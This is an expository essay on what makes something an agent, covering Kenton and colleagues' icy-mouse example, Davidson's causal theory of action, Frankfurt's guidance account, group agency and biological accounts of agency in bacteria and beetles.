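# What makes something an agent, and how agents can be identified

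## The problem of telling agents from other things

An agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. People are the standard example. Philosophers have mostly reserved the word for beings that act intentionally, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Aristotle and Hume. But some biologists call bacteria agents, economists call firms agents, and some work in artificial intelligence applies the word even to thermostats. In a still broader sense, any two things that affect each other are acting on each other, so agents are practically everywhere.

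There is no agreed rule for choosing between these usages. *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, a survey of the field edited by the philosopher Luca Ferrero, has no chapter on what agency is. Ferrero explains this by saying that people have a fairly good intuitive grasp of the core instances, but that it is far from clear whether anyone could give an uncontroversial account of the concept.

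Telling agents from other things matters beyond the philosophy of action. People hold one another responsible for what they do and not for what merely happens to them, so blame requires some way to tell the two apart. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, also asks whether agency could contribute to the moral status of non-human beings. In biology, the dispute is over whether organisms are agents or only behave as if they were, a distinction the philosopher Samir Okasha emphasises in Quanta Magazine (2026). *Biological agency* disputes the claim that the agency of organisms resists explanation by mechanisms or natural selection. For AI, *Agency from a causal perspective* lists practical uses of a better understanding of agency, including checking whether a given model is dangerously agentic and designing systems that are not agents. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026),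 the features that make agency a powerful source of learning and problem-solving, such as the capacity to identify sub-goals, also make it a distinctive source of risk.

### Seven cases

Seven cases cover most of the disputed ground.

- A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use it as an example of something accidentally optimal. It reduces the flow of water as well as a purpose-made plug would, but by luck.
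- A thermostat, which turns on the heat when the temperature drops below a set point. Unlike the rock, it responds to its surroundings, and its makers built it for a purpose.
- A bacterium, which avoids noxious stimuli and keeps itself alive. It has no nervous system, and hardly anyone would credit it with beliefs.
- A mouse in a small grid, looking for cheese.
- A lookup table: a program that stores every input it could receive, with an output beside each, and responds by finding the right row. In principle someone could fill one in by recording a chess master's reply to every position. The table would then play like the master and calculate nothing.
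- A firm that sets its price to maximise profit. Its parts are people, who are agents already, and it is unclear whether the firm's agency is anything over and above theirs.
- A human.

### The mouse, and some vocabulary

Kenton and colleagues use a mouse example to keep the mathematics simple. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1, and the mouse cannot see it before choosing. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

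A policy is a rule that specifies what a system does, or the probability of each possible action, given what it has observed. This mouse observes nothing, so its policy is a single number, the probability r of choosing right. If it could smell the cheese, its policy would need a separate probability for each smell.

A utility function represents a goal by assigning numerical scores to outcomes. Here the scores are the 1 and the 0, and assigning them doesn't imply anything about the mouse's brain. It is disputed whether anything inside an agent has to correspond to its utility function.

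Expected utility is a policy's average score, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A mouse that chooses right reaches the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or if it slips and the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). So choosing right has an expected utility of 0.7, and choosing left has 0.3. A mouse that chooses right with probability r has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest when r is 1.

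Different odds can reverse this. If p is the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and q is the probability that the cheese is on the right, then choosing right beats choosing left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Right is therefore better when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and left is better when one is above and the other below. If either is exactly one half, the choice makes no difference. On very slippery ice, where the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose, it should choose left to arrive on the right.

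A causal graph shows which variables directly influence which. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. For the mouse the graph is a chain:

choice → position → utility

There is no direct arrow from choice to utility, because the choice affects the mouse's chance of getting cheese only through where the mouse ends up.

An intervention sets a variable from outside to see what else changes. For example, someone could lift the mouse and put it down in the right-hand square, and its chance of cheese would then be 0.9 whatever it had chosen. Intervening is different from observing. If the mouse chooses each side half the time, seeing it on the right raises the probability that it chose right to 0.75. But an experimenter who puts it there learns nothing about its choice, and the probability stays at 0.5, because influence runs only in the direction of the arrows.

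One can also intervene on the odds. Moving the cheese so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1 swaps the two values, so left is now worth 0.7 and right 0.3. A mouse that learns of the move, for instance over many trials, can change its policy, but it is too late to do so if the mouse is already sliding across the ice when the cheese moves. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions made before a system settles on its policy from those made after, and their test for agency is whether the policy adapts.

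The arithmetic does not show that the mouse is an agent, because a clockwork toy that always set off to the right, whatever the odds, would also have an expected utility of 0.7 in the mouse's place. The toy's good score would be as accidental as the rock's success in blocking the pipe.

### Four questions

People who argue about whether the toy or the thermostat is an agent tend to mix up four questions: what the word "agent" means, what makes something an agent, how to detect agency, and whether agency comes in degrees.

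Some of the disagreement over what counts as an agent is only about the meaning of the word. Okasha, in *The Concept of Agent in Biology* (2024), separates four senses. A minimal agent does something, as opposed to having something done to it. An intelligent agent, in the sense used in AI, senses its environment and responds. The rational agent of economics makes choices consistent enough that it appears to maximise a utility function. The intentional agent of philosophy acts on beliefs and desires. A thermostat is an agent in the AI sense but not in the philosophical one, so two people who argue over whether it is an agent may be using the word differently. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a similar mismatch, with AI researchers often describing agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility.

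Computer scientists do not agree on a definition either. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes a 1999 textbook stating that no definition was universally accepted. The company definitions she cites from 2024 also differ. Anthropic's requires the language model to direct its own processes and use of tools, while LangChain's requires only that the model decide the control flow of an application. A paper can settle the question for its own purposes by stipulating a definition. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets aside the broad, metaphorical sense in which a thermostat or a cell is "agent-like" and studies only the deliberative agency that underlies human decisions.

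Even if everyone agrees that an agent is a system that pursues goals, there is still the harder question of what must be true of a system for it to pursue a goal. An account of agency is an answer to this question, a claim about what makes something an agent. One possible account is that the system must have internal states that represent the goal and cause its movements. Another is that an observer need only be able to predict the system well by attributing the goal to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no obvious obstacle to attributing intentional agency to artificial systems if predictive success is enough, but if the right internal states are necessary, it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them.

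A procedure for finding agents is different from a definition of agency. Litmus paper identifies acids without explaining what an acid is, and someone could have the right definition of agency but no way to apply it. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) seek such a procedure without endorsing a single definition. They propose a measurable condition that they think any agent must meet: the way it transforms inputs must change over time as a result of its own past activity. A thermostat fails, as would a lookup table whose rows never change. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a system that meets it may not be an agent.

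Kagan and colleagues also object to inferring agency from outward behaviour alone. The best poker player can lose with bad cards, so results are a poor guide to capacity, and very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They add that the inference is circular, because behaviour then becomes the de facto marker of agency. This last objection seems too quick. For someone who thinks that agency consists in a pattern of behaviour, the behaviour is both the evidence of agency and the agency itself, so the argument has to be about whether that view is right.

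It is also easy to confuse how we detect agency with what agency is. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency depends on choices the observer makes, such as where to draw the line around the system, and they conclude that agency itself depends on those choices. The conclusion may be true, but it needs further argument, because a measurement can depend on the observer's choices even when the thing measured does not. For example, changing the origin of a map changes a mountain's coordinates without changing the mountain.

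It is also unclear whether agency comes in degrees. Abel and colleagues start from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which requires a system to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in light of that goal. A system that lacks any one of these is not an agent, so agency is all or nothing under this definition. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that this sort of demarcation is unhelpful, because he doubts that agency has a sharp cutoff.

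Dung argues that the question of which of two systems has more agency does not always have an answer. He places systems on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's mediation), planning, and intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons. A pocket calculator has no goal-directedness because it doesn't continuously seek out or maintain any state, whereas ascribing to a chess engine the goal of capturing the queen can help predict what it will do. A bacterium has some efficacy because it moves and changes its surroundings unaided. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lacks efficacy in Dung's sense but scores high on the other four dimensions. The bacterium therefore scores higher on efficacy and far lower on other dimensions, so the two cannot be ranked overall.

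Agency can come in degrees and still have a threshold, so someone who accepts that it does come in degrees may still need to say where it begins. Bent, for example, first requires a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour and a persisting record of the environment's state, and only then rates how agent-like the system is.

### What an account should deliver

An account of agency must count humans as agents and rocks as non-agents, or it is describing something else. It should also explain why a rock is not an agent, in a way that applies to other things. The definition "agents are things not made of stone" classifies humans and rocks correctly but gives no such explanation. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a rock in a pipe is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, and the same reason rules out a clockwork toy.

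People most need an account of agency in unclear cases, but those are also the cases where an account is hardest to check. Kagan and colleagues treat the common intuition that a thermostat is not a true agent as evidence that behavioural definitions have limits. The intuition deserves some weight, but probably not much, because few people have thought hard about thermostats. An account that explains the clear cases well might reasonably overrule it. An account can also be useful without determining whether a bacterium or a firm is an agent, if it identifies what an investigator would need to find out to decide.

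How one tells agents from other things depends a lot on which clear case one starts from. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm, and that this makes it hard to give positive accounts of more elementary forms of agency. A theory that fits humans may exclude bacteria because they have no beliefs. Its defenders then have to decide whether bacteria are not agents or the theory is too narrow.

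## Accounts based on human action

A person can raise an arm, or the arm can jerk upwards in a spasm. The two movements may look the same, but only the raising is something the person did. Accounts based on human action start from this contrast and aim to explain what the raising has that the spasm lacks.

The most widely held view is that actions have mental causes of a particular kind. Davidson developed this view in papers reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). When he published the earliest, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", in 1963, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn that consensus.

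### Acting for a reason

In Davidson's main example, a man flips a switch and thereby turns on the light, illuminates the room, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as a single action with four descriptions. The man flips the switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson calls such a pair a primary reason. The first part is a "pro attitude", which may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim, and the second is a belief that the action is of the kind the attitude favours.

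A primary reason must cause the action and also rationalise it, that is, show what the agent saw in it. Whether a reason rationalises an action depends on how the action is described. A man's desire for light makes sense of his flipping the switch but not of his alerting a prowler, although these are the same event. He therefore flipped the switch intentionally and alerted the prowler unintentionally.

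Davidson brings in causation because someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose you are poisoning Charles, and you want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire would give you a reason to poison him, and Davidson points out that you could be wrong about which one made you do it. The obvious way to understand that mistake is as a mistake about which desire caused the poisoning. Davidson argues partly by default, since he thinks nobody had a rival explanation of the "because" in "he did it because he wanted to".

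Davidson's opponents objected that causes involve laws, and that no law links having a reason with acting on it, since people who receive the same threat do not all respond alike. He replied that a causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events, under some description. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, no one looks for a law about page numbers. Similarly, the law that covers a desire and an arm movement may be stated in neurological or chemical terms, with no reference to desires.

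This explains intentional action, but people also do things by mistake. In "Agency" (1971), Davidson proposes that an event is a person's action if they did it intentionally under at least one description. If someone intentionally empties a cup that she thinks holds tea, but it holds coffee, she spills the coffee by mistake. Spilling the coffee is still her action, because it is the same event as emptying the cup, which she did intentionally. If someone else jogs her arm and the coffee spills, she didn't spill it intentionally under any description, so the spilling isn't her action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explaining action in general through intentional action is central to the standard conception.

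The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe worried that the test counts too many things as actions. Someone who trips over a carpet while crossing a room is crossing it intentionally, and *Anscombe's Critique of Chisholm's Theory of Agency* reports her fear that the trip might then be an action too, as part of the crossing. Davidson's answer is that the walking caused the trip, and the effect of an action is not the action itself. This seems right about the carpet, but it means that one has to know where an action ends and its effects begin before applying the test. Alvarez and Hyman argue in *Agents and their actions* that the test leaves too much out, because some human actions are intentional under no description and some agents are inanimate. If they are right on either point, intention cannot be what separates agents from everything else.

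Davidson also describes a way to identify actions without defining them. Once a man has moved his finger intentionally, we credit him with the effects too, and say that he flicked the switch, lit the room and alerted the prowler. Davidson calls this the accordion effect, a name he takes from Joel Feinberg. If a batter hits a ball through a window, we say that the batter broke the window, but not that the bat did. Davidson thinks that the accordion effect is a mark of agency but that it doesn't explain what made the finger movement an action in the first place.

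### Deviant causal chains

A belief and a desire can rationalise a movement and cause it without the movement being an action. In Davidson's example from "Freedom to Act" (1973), a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of them. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his hands loosen, but he does not let go intentionally.

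Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also occur outside the body. Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett the case of a man whose shot misses his enemy but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired the gun intentionally, so he certainly acted, and the only doubt is whether he killed intentionally. The climber's case is more serious for an account of agency, because he may not have acted at all.

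An obvious repair is to require that the belief and desire cause the movement in the right way. But "the right way" seems to mean the way reasons cause movements when someone acts on them, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

Philosophers have made several attempts to say more. David Armstrong proposed that the chain of events should roughly match the agent's practical reasoning. This handles the case of the pigs, which were not part of the shooter's plan. It helps less with the climber, because his chain of events goes wrong inside him, before he begins to carry out any plan. One could add that the belief and desire must first make him want to loosen his hold. Davidson saw that this doesn't help, because the new want could unnerve the climber just as the old one did.

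Alfred Mele and Paul Moser offered a much longer definition in 1994, which *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013) quotes in full. The agent must be "suitably guided" by a plan, and must meet further conditions on her evidence, skill and reliability. The word "suitably" occurs five times. Most definitions contain some vague words, but this one depends on "suitably" to exclude the climber.

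Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalise it. He still held the causal theory, and he could, because actions can have mental causes even if nobody can state which causal routes count. But without a statement of those routes, the theory is less useful for finding agents. We know that the climber's case is deviant because we already know what it is like for a person to let go on purpose. We would have no such knowledge about an unfamiliar system.

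### Frankfurt's guidance account

In *The problem of action* (1978, reprinted 1988), Harry Frankfurt rejects the causal theory. He accepts that actions probably have causes, as other events do, but denies that having a particular causal history is any part of what makes something an action. He thinks it depends on whether the person is guiding the movement while it happens. The climber isn't guiding his hands when they slip, so he isn't acting, regardless of how his desires caused the slip.

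Guiding behaviour means being ready to correct it. In the passage that Di Nucci quotes, Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interference, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. The adjustments need not occur. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. He is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to intervene and in a position to do so.

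For Frankfurt, however, a purposive movement is an action only if the agent guides it, rather than merely some mechanism inside the agent doing so. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, for example. This process is well regulated, but the person isn't regulating it, so it isn't an action.

Frankfurt's best-known example is a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls its legs, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the movements have a purpose for the spider. If a boy tied strings to its legs and pulled them, the legs might move in the same pattern, but the spider would not be walking. Frankfurt holds that the same contrast exists between a person raising an arm and the arm jerking upwards. Spiders presumably don't reflect on reasons, so the contrast can't be explained by a capacity for reflection, or by anything else that people have and spiders lack.

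One could resist this argument by saying that spiders do have intentions. In his lecture notes, *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, Butterfill asks whether we are sure they don't, and he points to research on spider cognition. If they do, the causal theory may cover them after all. One could also deny that the contrast is the same in both cases. The spider and the person both control their limbs, but a person's action could still involve more than control. So the argument is strong against the claim that only reflective creatures act, but weaker against the claim that people act in a special way.

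Di Nucci uses guidance to develop deviant chains into a more general objection to causal theories. We refuse to call the climber's slip intentional because he has lost control, which suggests that action requires control. If so, a movement's causal history isn't enough to make it an action. Di Nucci admits that this is too quick, because a causal theorist might be able to explain control causally, for instance by requiring the intention to keep guiding the movement after starting it. The two sides are then fairly close, but they still disagree over whether the guiding has to come from states with the right content, such as an intention to let go, or whether a readiness to correct the movement is enough.

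### The disappearing agent

Frankfurt needs the guidance to belong to the agent, and it is hard to say what that involves. The causal theory faces a sharper version of this difficulty. On that theory, a belief and a desire cause a movement, perhaps by way of an intention. Events inside the person alone produce the movement, and the person seems to be only the place where those events occur. David Velleman, in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), described the problem as one "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" (quoted in *Agency and Alienation*).

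Velleman gives an example in which he meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. He takes offence at some casual remarks, raises his voice, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had given rise to a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had produced his hurtful words. His attitudes caused and rationalised what he said, and nothing like the climber's nerves intervened. But it seems to him that the resolution, rather than he himself, produced the words. Velleman contrasts this with what he calls full-blooded action, in which the agent forms an intention by considering reasons and then carries it out.

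Davidson had answered an earlier version of the objection in 1963. A. I. Melden had argued that if desires caused our conduct, we would be helpless victims of whatever occurred in us. Davidson replied that this assumes every cause needs someone to do the causing. Some causes, including a person's own reasons, have no agent. When those reasons cause a movement, their causing it is what the person's acting consists in, so the person isn't their victim.

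Davidson thinks that bringing the agent back as an extra cause, in addition to the events, achieves nothing. If the agent's causing of a simple movement is a separate event, then either it is a further action, in which case the movement wasn't the simplest thing the agent did, or it is a causing that is not a doing, which is more obscure than agency itself. If it is not a separate event, then "she caused her action" adds nothing to "she acted".

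Velleman's own solution stays within the causal theory. He looks for a mental state that does what we expect the agent to do, and proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire can add its force to whichever motive the person thinks is better supported by reasons. A person can step back from her anger or ambition and ask whether to act on it, but she can't assess this desire in the same way without being moved by it. So Velleman thinks it is a good candidate for the agent's role.

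Some philosophers find the standard story unsatisfying. In *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental*, Wallace thinks it defies common sense to suppose that an agent's causal role is nothing more than that of mental events. *Agency and Alienation* rejects the standard story altogether and starts from the agent's place in the world. Pereboom is cautiously sympathetic to the general form of the objection.

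The example of the friend seems to show that a belief and a desire are not enough for full-blooded action. It is less clear that events could never be enough. Digestion consists entirely of events in the gut, and no one concludes from this that the stomach plays no part in it. Agency may be different, but the objector has to say why. Velleman's solution also has a drawback. A spider, and probably a mouse, could not act in the full-blooded sense, because it has no desire to act in accordance with reasons.

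### Groups

A firm has no brain, but one can still ask whether anything in it plays the part of a belief or a desire. Christian List and Philip Pettit take this route in their book *Group Agency* (2011). As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out, they hold that a system is an agent if and only if it has

- representational states, which play the part of beliefs,
- motivational states, which play the part of desires, and
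- a capacity to process these states and act on them.

These conditions are functional, meaning that they concern what the states do rather than what they are made of, and they don't require consciousness. Pettit describes a robot from the book that scans a table top for glasses, cups and bottles lying on their sides and sets them upright, adjusting for their size, shape and distance. List and Pettit argue that companies, governments, churches and universities can also meet the conditions.

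The discursive dilemma shows that a group's beliefs cannot simply be whatever most of its members believe. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke its terms.

| | Valid contract? | Terms broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
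| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view on each question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable, which can't all be right given the law.

This doesn't happen often. A judge can take four consistent positions on the two premises, so three judges can vote in 64 ways, and only six of those produce the clash. But a court that needs to be consistent whatever its members think can't decide every question by majority vote. It could vote on the premises and derive the verdict, but then the defendant is liable although two of the three judges think otherwise. Or it could vote only on the verdict, but then it finds for the defendant although no majority rejects either premise.

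So to stay consistent, a group may have to hold a view that most of its members reject. This is good evidence that we can't always learn a group's judgment on a question by polling its members on it. It also makes it useful to treat the court as having its own position, for example when predicting how it will decide a later case in light of its earlier rulings.

The dilemma does not prove that the court is an agent. A researcher could send the same three questions to three strangers, apply the premise-based rule to their answers, and get a consistent set of judgments that most of them reject in part. The strangers would not be an agent, because nothing would be using those judgments to pursue a goal. The members' votes and the rule for combining them also fully determine the court's view, so the dilemma does not show that this view is independent of the members.

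Consistency on one case is also a modest achievement. According to Rovane, List and Pettit respond to results like this one by proposing constraints on how groups combine their members' attitudes, so that group agents can avoid such failures of rationality. She adds that these constraints would completely vindicate their realism about group agents if they let groups reason as normal adult humans do. Whether actual groups reason this way is a further question, and a well-run court might do so even if a crowd does not.

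### Which of the seven cases qualify

Davidson's theory demands a belief and a desire that together cause and rationalise what the candidate does. Humans qualify easily. The rock has no beliefs or desires, and neither does the bacterium, on any ordinary understanding of belief. The thermostat fails as well, unless one is willing to call its set point a desire and its temperature reading a belief. The mouse depends on whether it has something like a belief about where the cheese is, which watching it turn right once would not settle. (Davidson ties the attribution of beliefs to interpretation, which raises questions of its own.)

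The lookup table plays chess exactly as the master does, but on the causal theory this doesn't make it an agent. The master moved her queen because she wanted to win and thought the move would help, whereas the table's move came from a matching row. Her reasons may explain why the row contains that move, but they aren't the table's reasons.

The firm qualifies only if one accepts List and Pettit's functional reading of belief and desire, and if the firm's procedures keep an estimate of costs and demand and use it to set the price. If a manager sets prices on a whim, the manager would still qualify, but the firm might not.

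Frankfurt's account counts more simple systems as agents. The mouse is an agent if it would correct its course when something pushed it aside, and we can judge this without settling what it believes. The bacterium could qualify too, provided that the organism, and not just a mechanism within it, does the guiding. A thermostat also compensates for interference, for instance by turning on the heat when someone opens a window, so correction alone does not exclude it. To exclude the thermostat but include the spider, Frankfurt needs to explain what makes guidance a system's own. Human action offers little help with this, because in the human case we already know whose guidance it is.

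## Accounts based on living organisms

Frankfurt needed to explain why a spider's corrections are its own and a thermostat's are not. One possible explanation from biology is that the spider's survival depends on what it does. It starves if it doesn't find food, whereas a thermostat works just as well in a freezing house.

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turn this idea into a definition. They expect few people to dispute that an agent is a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. They start from this description and ask what each part of it requires.

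### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does when it builds and repairs its own membrane. They call this the individuality condition. By contrast, a desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to treat them as one thing. Barandiaran and colleagues think an agent can't get its boundary from an observer in this way, because the observer is presumably an agent too. Another observer would then have to draw that one's boundary, and so on without end.

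The regress argument proves less than they want. It shows that some agent must have a boundary that no observer gave it. But once there is one such agent, it could draw boundaries for thermostats and everything else. (Abel and colleagues go further and argue that every boundary, like the other conditions, depends on an observer's choices.)

An agent must also be the source of its interaction with its surroundings, which Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. This is hard to define because a system and its environment always act on each other physically. One proposal is that the system is the source when it supplies the energy. A cell uses its own energy when it pumps ions out through its membrane, but not when it bursts because water has seeped in. But a gliding bird directs its flight while using very little energy. Another proposal is to look for statistical signs that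 changes in the system come before changes in the environment. This method has trouble distinguishing a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, since the two descents differ only in the first split second.

Their own proposal is that an agent changes the terms of the interaction. They express it in three equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

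Δp = H(S), over an interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how the two affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third has no counterpart for the environment because the system sometimes changes p, a part of those conditions, and the environment typically does not. For example, a diver who pushes off from a cliff changes the conditions from solid ground to free fall, even though gravity causes nearly all of the movement that follows.

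Tremors in Parkinson's disease meet both of these conditions, since the person's own body produces and powers them. But they are not actions, because they serve no purpose. So Barandiaran and colleagues add a normativity condition, which requires an agent to regulate its interactions by a standard that it can meet or fail to meet. Planets don't satisfy this condition, because they can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The standard also has to belong to the agent, so an observer's approval of the result isn't enough.

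The same interaction must meet all of these conditions. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets one of the kitten's needs, but the mother regulates the interaction. The kitten is therefore not the agent of its own warming, although it may be an agent when it crawls towards her.

### How self-maintenance yields norms

Barandiaran and colleagues derive a standard of success and failure from the fact that living things are always running down. The reactions in a cell depend on one another for catalysts and materials, and on a membrane that keeps everything together. If the cell stops rebuilding itself, the reactions stop too. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the cell's continued existence, and it ought to do whatever keeps it going. Barandiaran and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that existence is the intrinsic goal of metabolism.

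In their full definition, a system is an agent with respect to a particular interaction if and only if

- it is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other process in the network, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation,
- the network depends on conditions that in turn depend on its environment, and
- the system changes the constraints on the interaction in a way that helps to maintain some of its own processes.

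The step from "needs" to "ought" is questionable. A fire needs oxygen to keep burning, but that doesn't mean it ought to get any. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that they use "ought" in a non-moral sense, to mean only that the system's own organisation divides outcomes into those it survives and those it doesn't. That seems enough for their purpose. A thermostat's set point has no such basis, because nothing about the thermostat makes 20 degrees better for it than 5.

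### A bacterium, a candle flame and a thermostat

A bacterium in a sugar gradient alternates straight runs with random tumbles. Its runs are longer where the sugar is more concentrated, so on average it moves toward more sugar. It registers only how the concentration changes over time, so it doesn't need a map or even a sense of space. The bacterium builds its own membrane, which gives it individuality. It changes its interaction with the water by altering how its flagella rotate, and the sugar it reaches feeds the metabolism that maintains the flagella. Barandiaran and colleagues count it as a clear case of agency.

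The definition can be applied to a candle flame, though they don't discuss this example. The heat melts the wax, the wick draws it up, the wax vaporises and burns, and the burning gives off more heat. Each process depends on another, and if one stops, they all stop. So a flame arguably has individuality, and it has needs, since a draught can put it out.

It is harder to say whether a flame does anything about its needs. Its heat makes the air rise, which draws in fresh oxygen and helps to keep it burning. Read literally, the last clause of the definition might cover even this, but the rising air is probably better understood as part of how a flame burns. A flame in a draught cannot change what it does to counter the threat, whereas a bacterium swims differently when sugar becomes scarcer. But this judgement depends on distinguishing a change in the terms of an interaction from the interaction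 itself, and Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers can often choose where to draw that line.

The thermostat has the opposite problem. It changes how it interacts with the room by switching on the heating when the temperature drops. But its parts don't maintain one another and would last just as well if it were never used, and its standard, the target temperature, comes from whoever set the dial.

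Alvaro Moreno and his collaborators developed a closely related account that ties agency more closely to metabolism. In 2000, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno described a minimal autonomous agent as a chemical system that actively constrains its own boundary conditions in order to maintain itself. Their example is a cell that pumps ions against a chemical gradient. The cell doesn't have to move to do this, so agency on this view doesn't require movement. Barandiaran and colleagues accept the example but don't require the network to be chemical. It can also consist of patterns of brain activity or social habits, so a person's way of life could have norms of its own, beyond those of the person's cells.

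### Burge on primitive agency

The philosopher Tyler Burge also wants an account that covers single-celled organisms, but he starts from examples. In a 2009 paper and in his book *The Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he lists eating, swimming, mating and navigating as clear cases of action, whether a human or a paramecium does them. He thinks philosophers who require agents to have beliefs and intentions have made agency too intellectual. In *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), Pollon quotes Burge describing primitive action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from the organism's central behavioural capacities and not purely from its subsystems.

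Primitive agency doesn't require representation. According to a review of Burge's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge treats perception as a form of representation and distinguishes it from merely registering information. A paramecium can act on what it registers without perceiving anything. When it eats, it turns its whole body so that its gullet faces the food, which makes eating something the animal does. Proteins also pass through its membrane, but this isn't behaviour because only a part of the animal is involved. Burge places passive behaviour, such as shivering, sneezing, or a deer freezing in headlights, between these two cases. The whole animal shivers, but the shivering doesn't come from its central capacities.

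Pollon objects that nobody can say what the central capacities are. For larger animals, Burge points to the central nervous system, but that system also controls shivering and sneezing. A paramecium has no nervous system, and the nearest substitute is the nucleus, which helps to regulate almost everything a cell does, including processes that Burge doesn't want to call actions. If the central capacities must control movement directly, the nucleus doesn't qualify, because sensors and channels in the cell membrane are what steer light-seeking algae.

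Burge could answer that he offers a guide to the examples, not a definition. Pollon thinks this makes the account trivial, since no biological finding could then count against it. This may be a little harsh, because there is a real difference between turning the whole body and moving a protein, but we can't use a contrast between clear cases to classify unclear ones. Pollon instead looks for organisms that move towards the best overall place for them, given competing needs. He finds that an alga and the water flea *Daphnia* both do this, trading off several features of their surroundings as they move. An observer can test for such trade-offs without locating a centre.

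### Babcock and McShea on internal control

All these accounts build an organism's goals and its agency into one package. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, take them apart. They follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in recognising goal-directed systems by two signs: persistence, which is a tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity, which is a tendency to find that path from many starting points. (Physical definitions of optimising systems rely on similar signs.)

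A dung beetle shows both. Once it has collected a ball of dung, it heads straight away from the pile to escape thieves, and it keeps its course over stones and through grass. It steers by polarised light from the sky, and beetles fitted with shields that blocked their view of the sky could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea argue that a map in the beetle's brain would mislead it whenever the ground had changed, and that a stored sequence of steps would fail at the first stumble.

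Babcock and McShea generalise from this. They argue that goal-directed things are always inside a larger field that guides them, and that because the field surrounds them, it can still guide them after they stray. Gravity is such a field, so on their account even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed.

The rock has little agency, though, because nothing inside it guides it. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one carried out by a rip current and the other getting away from noisy children. The current guides the first swimmer from outside. In the second swimmer, a large pattern of brain activity that corresponds to wanting quiet directs a smaller motor centre within it, which directs the muscles. A system is an agent to the extent that the fields guiding it are its own parts. More levels of internal guidance, and more systems running side by side,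 usually bring more agency, so a beetle has more than a bacterium and a human has more than either.

Babcock and McShea's disagreement with the autonomy view is narrow. In a 2015 book, Moreno and Matteo Mossio also locate the source of a bacterium's agency inside it, in its capacity to maintain itself, and both pairs count a bacterium climbing a food gradient as an agent. But Moreno and Mossio hold that the gradient triggers the bacterium's machinery, while Babcock and McShea hold that it guides the bacterium and that such outside guidance reduces agency.

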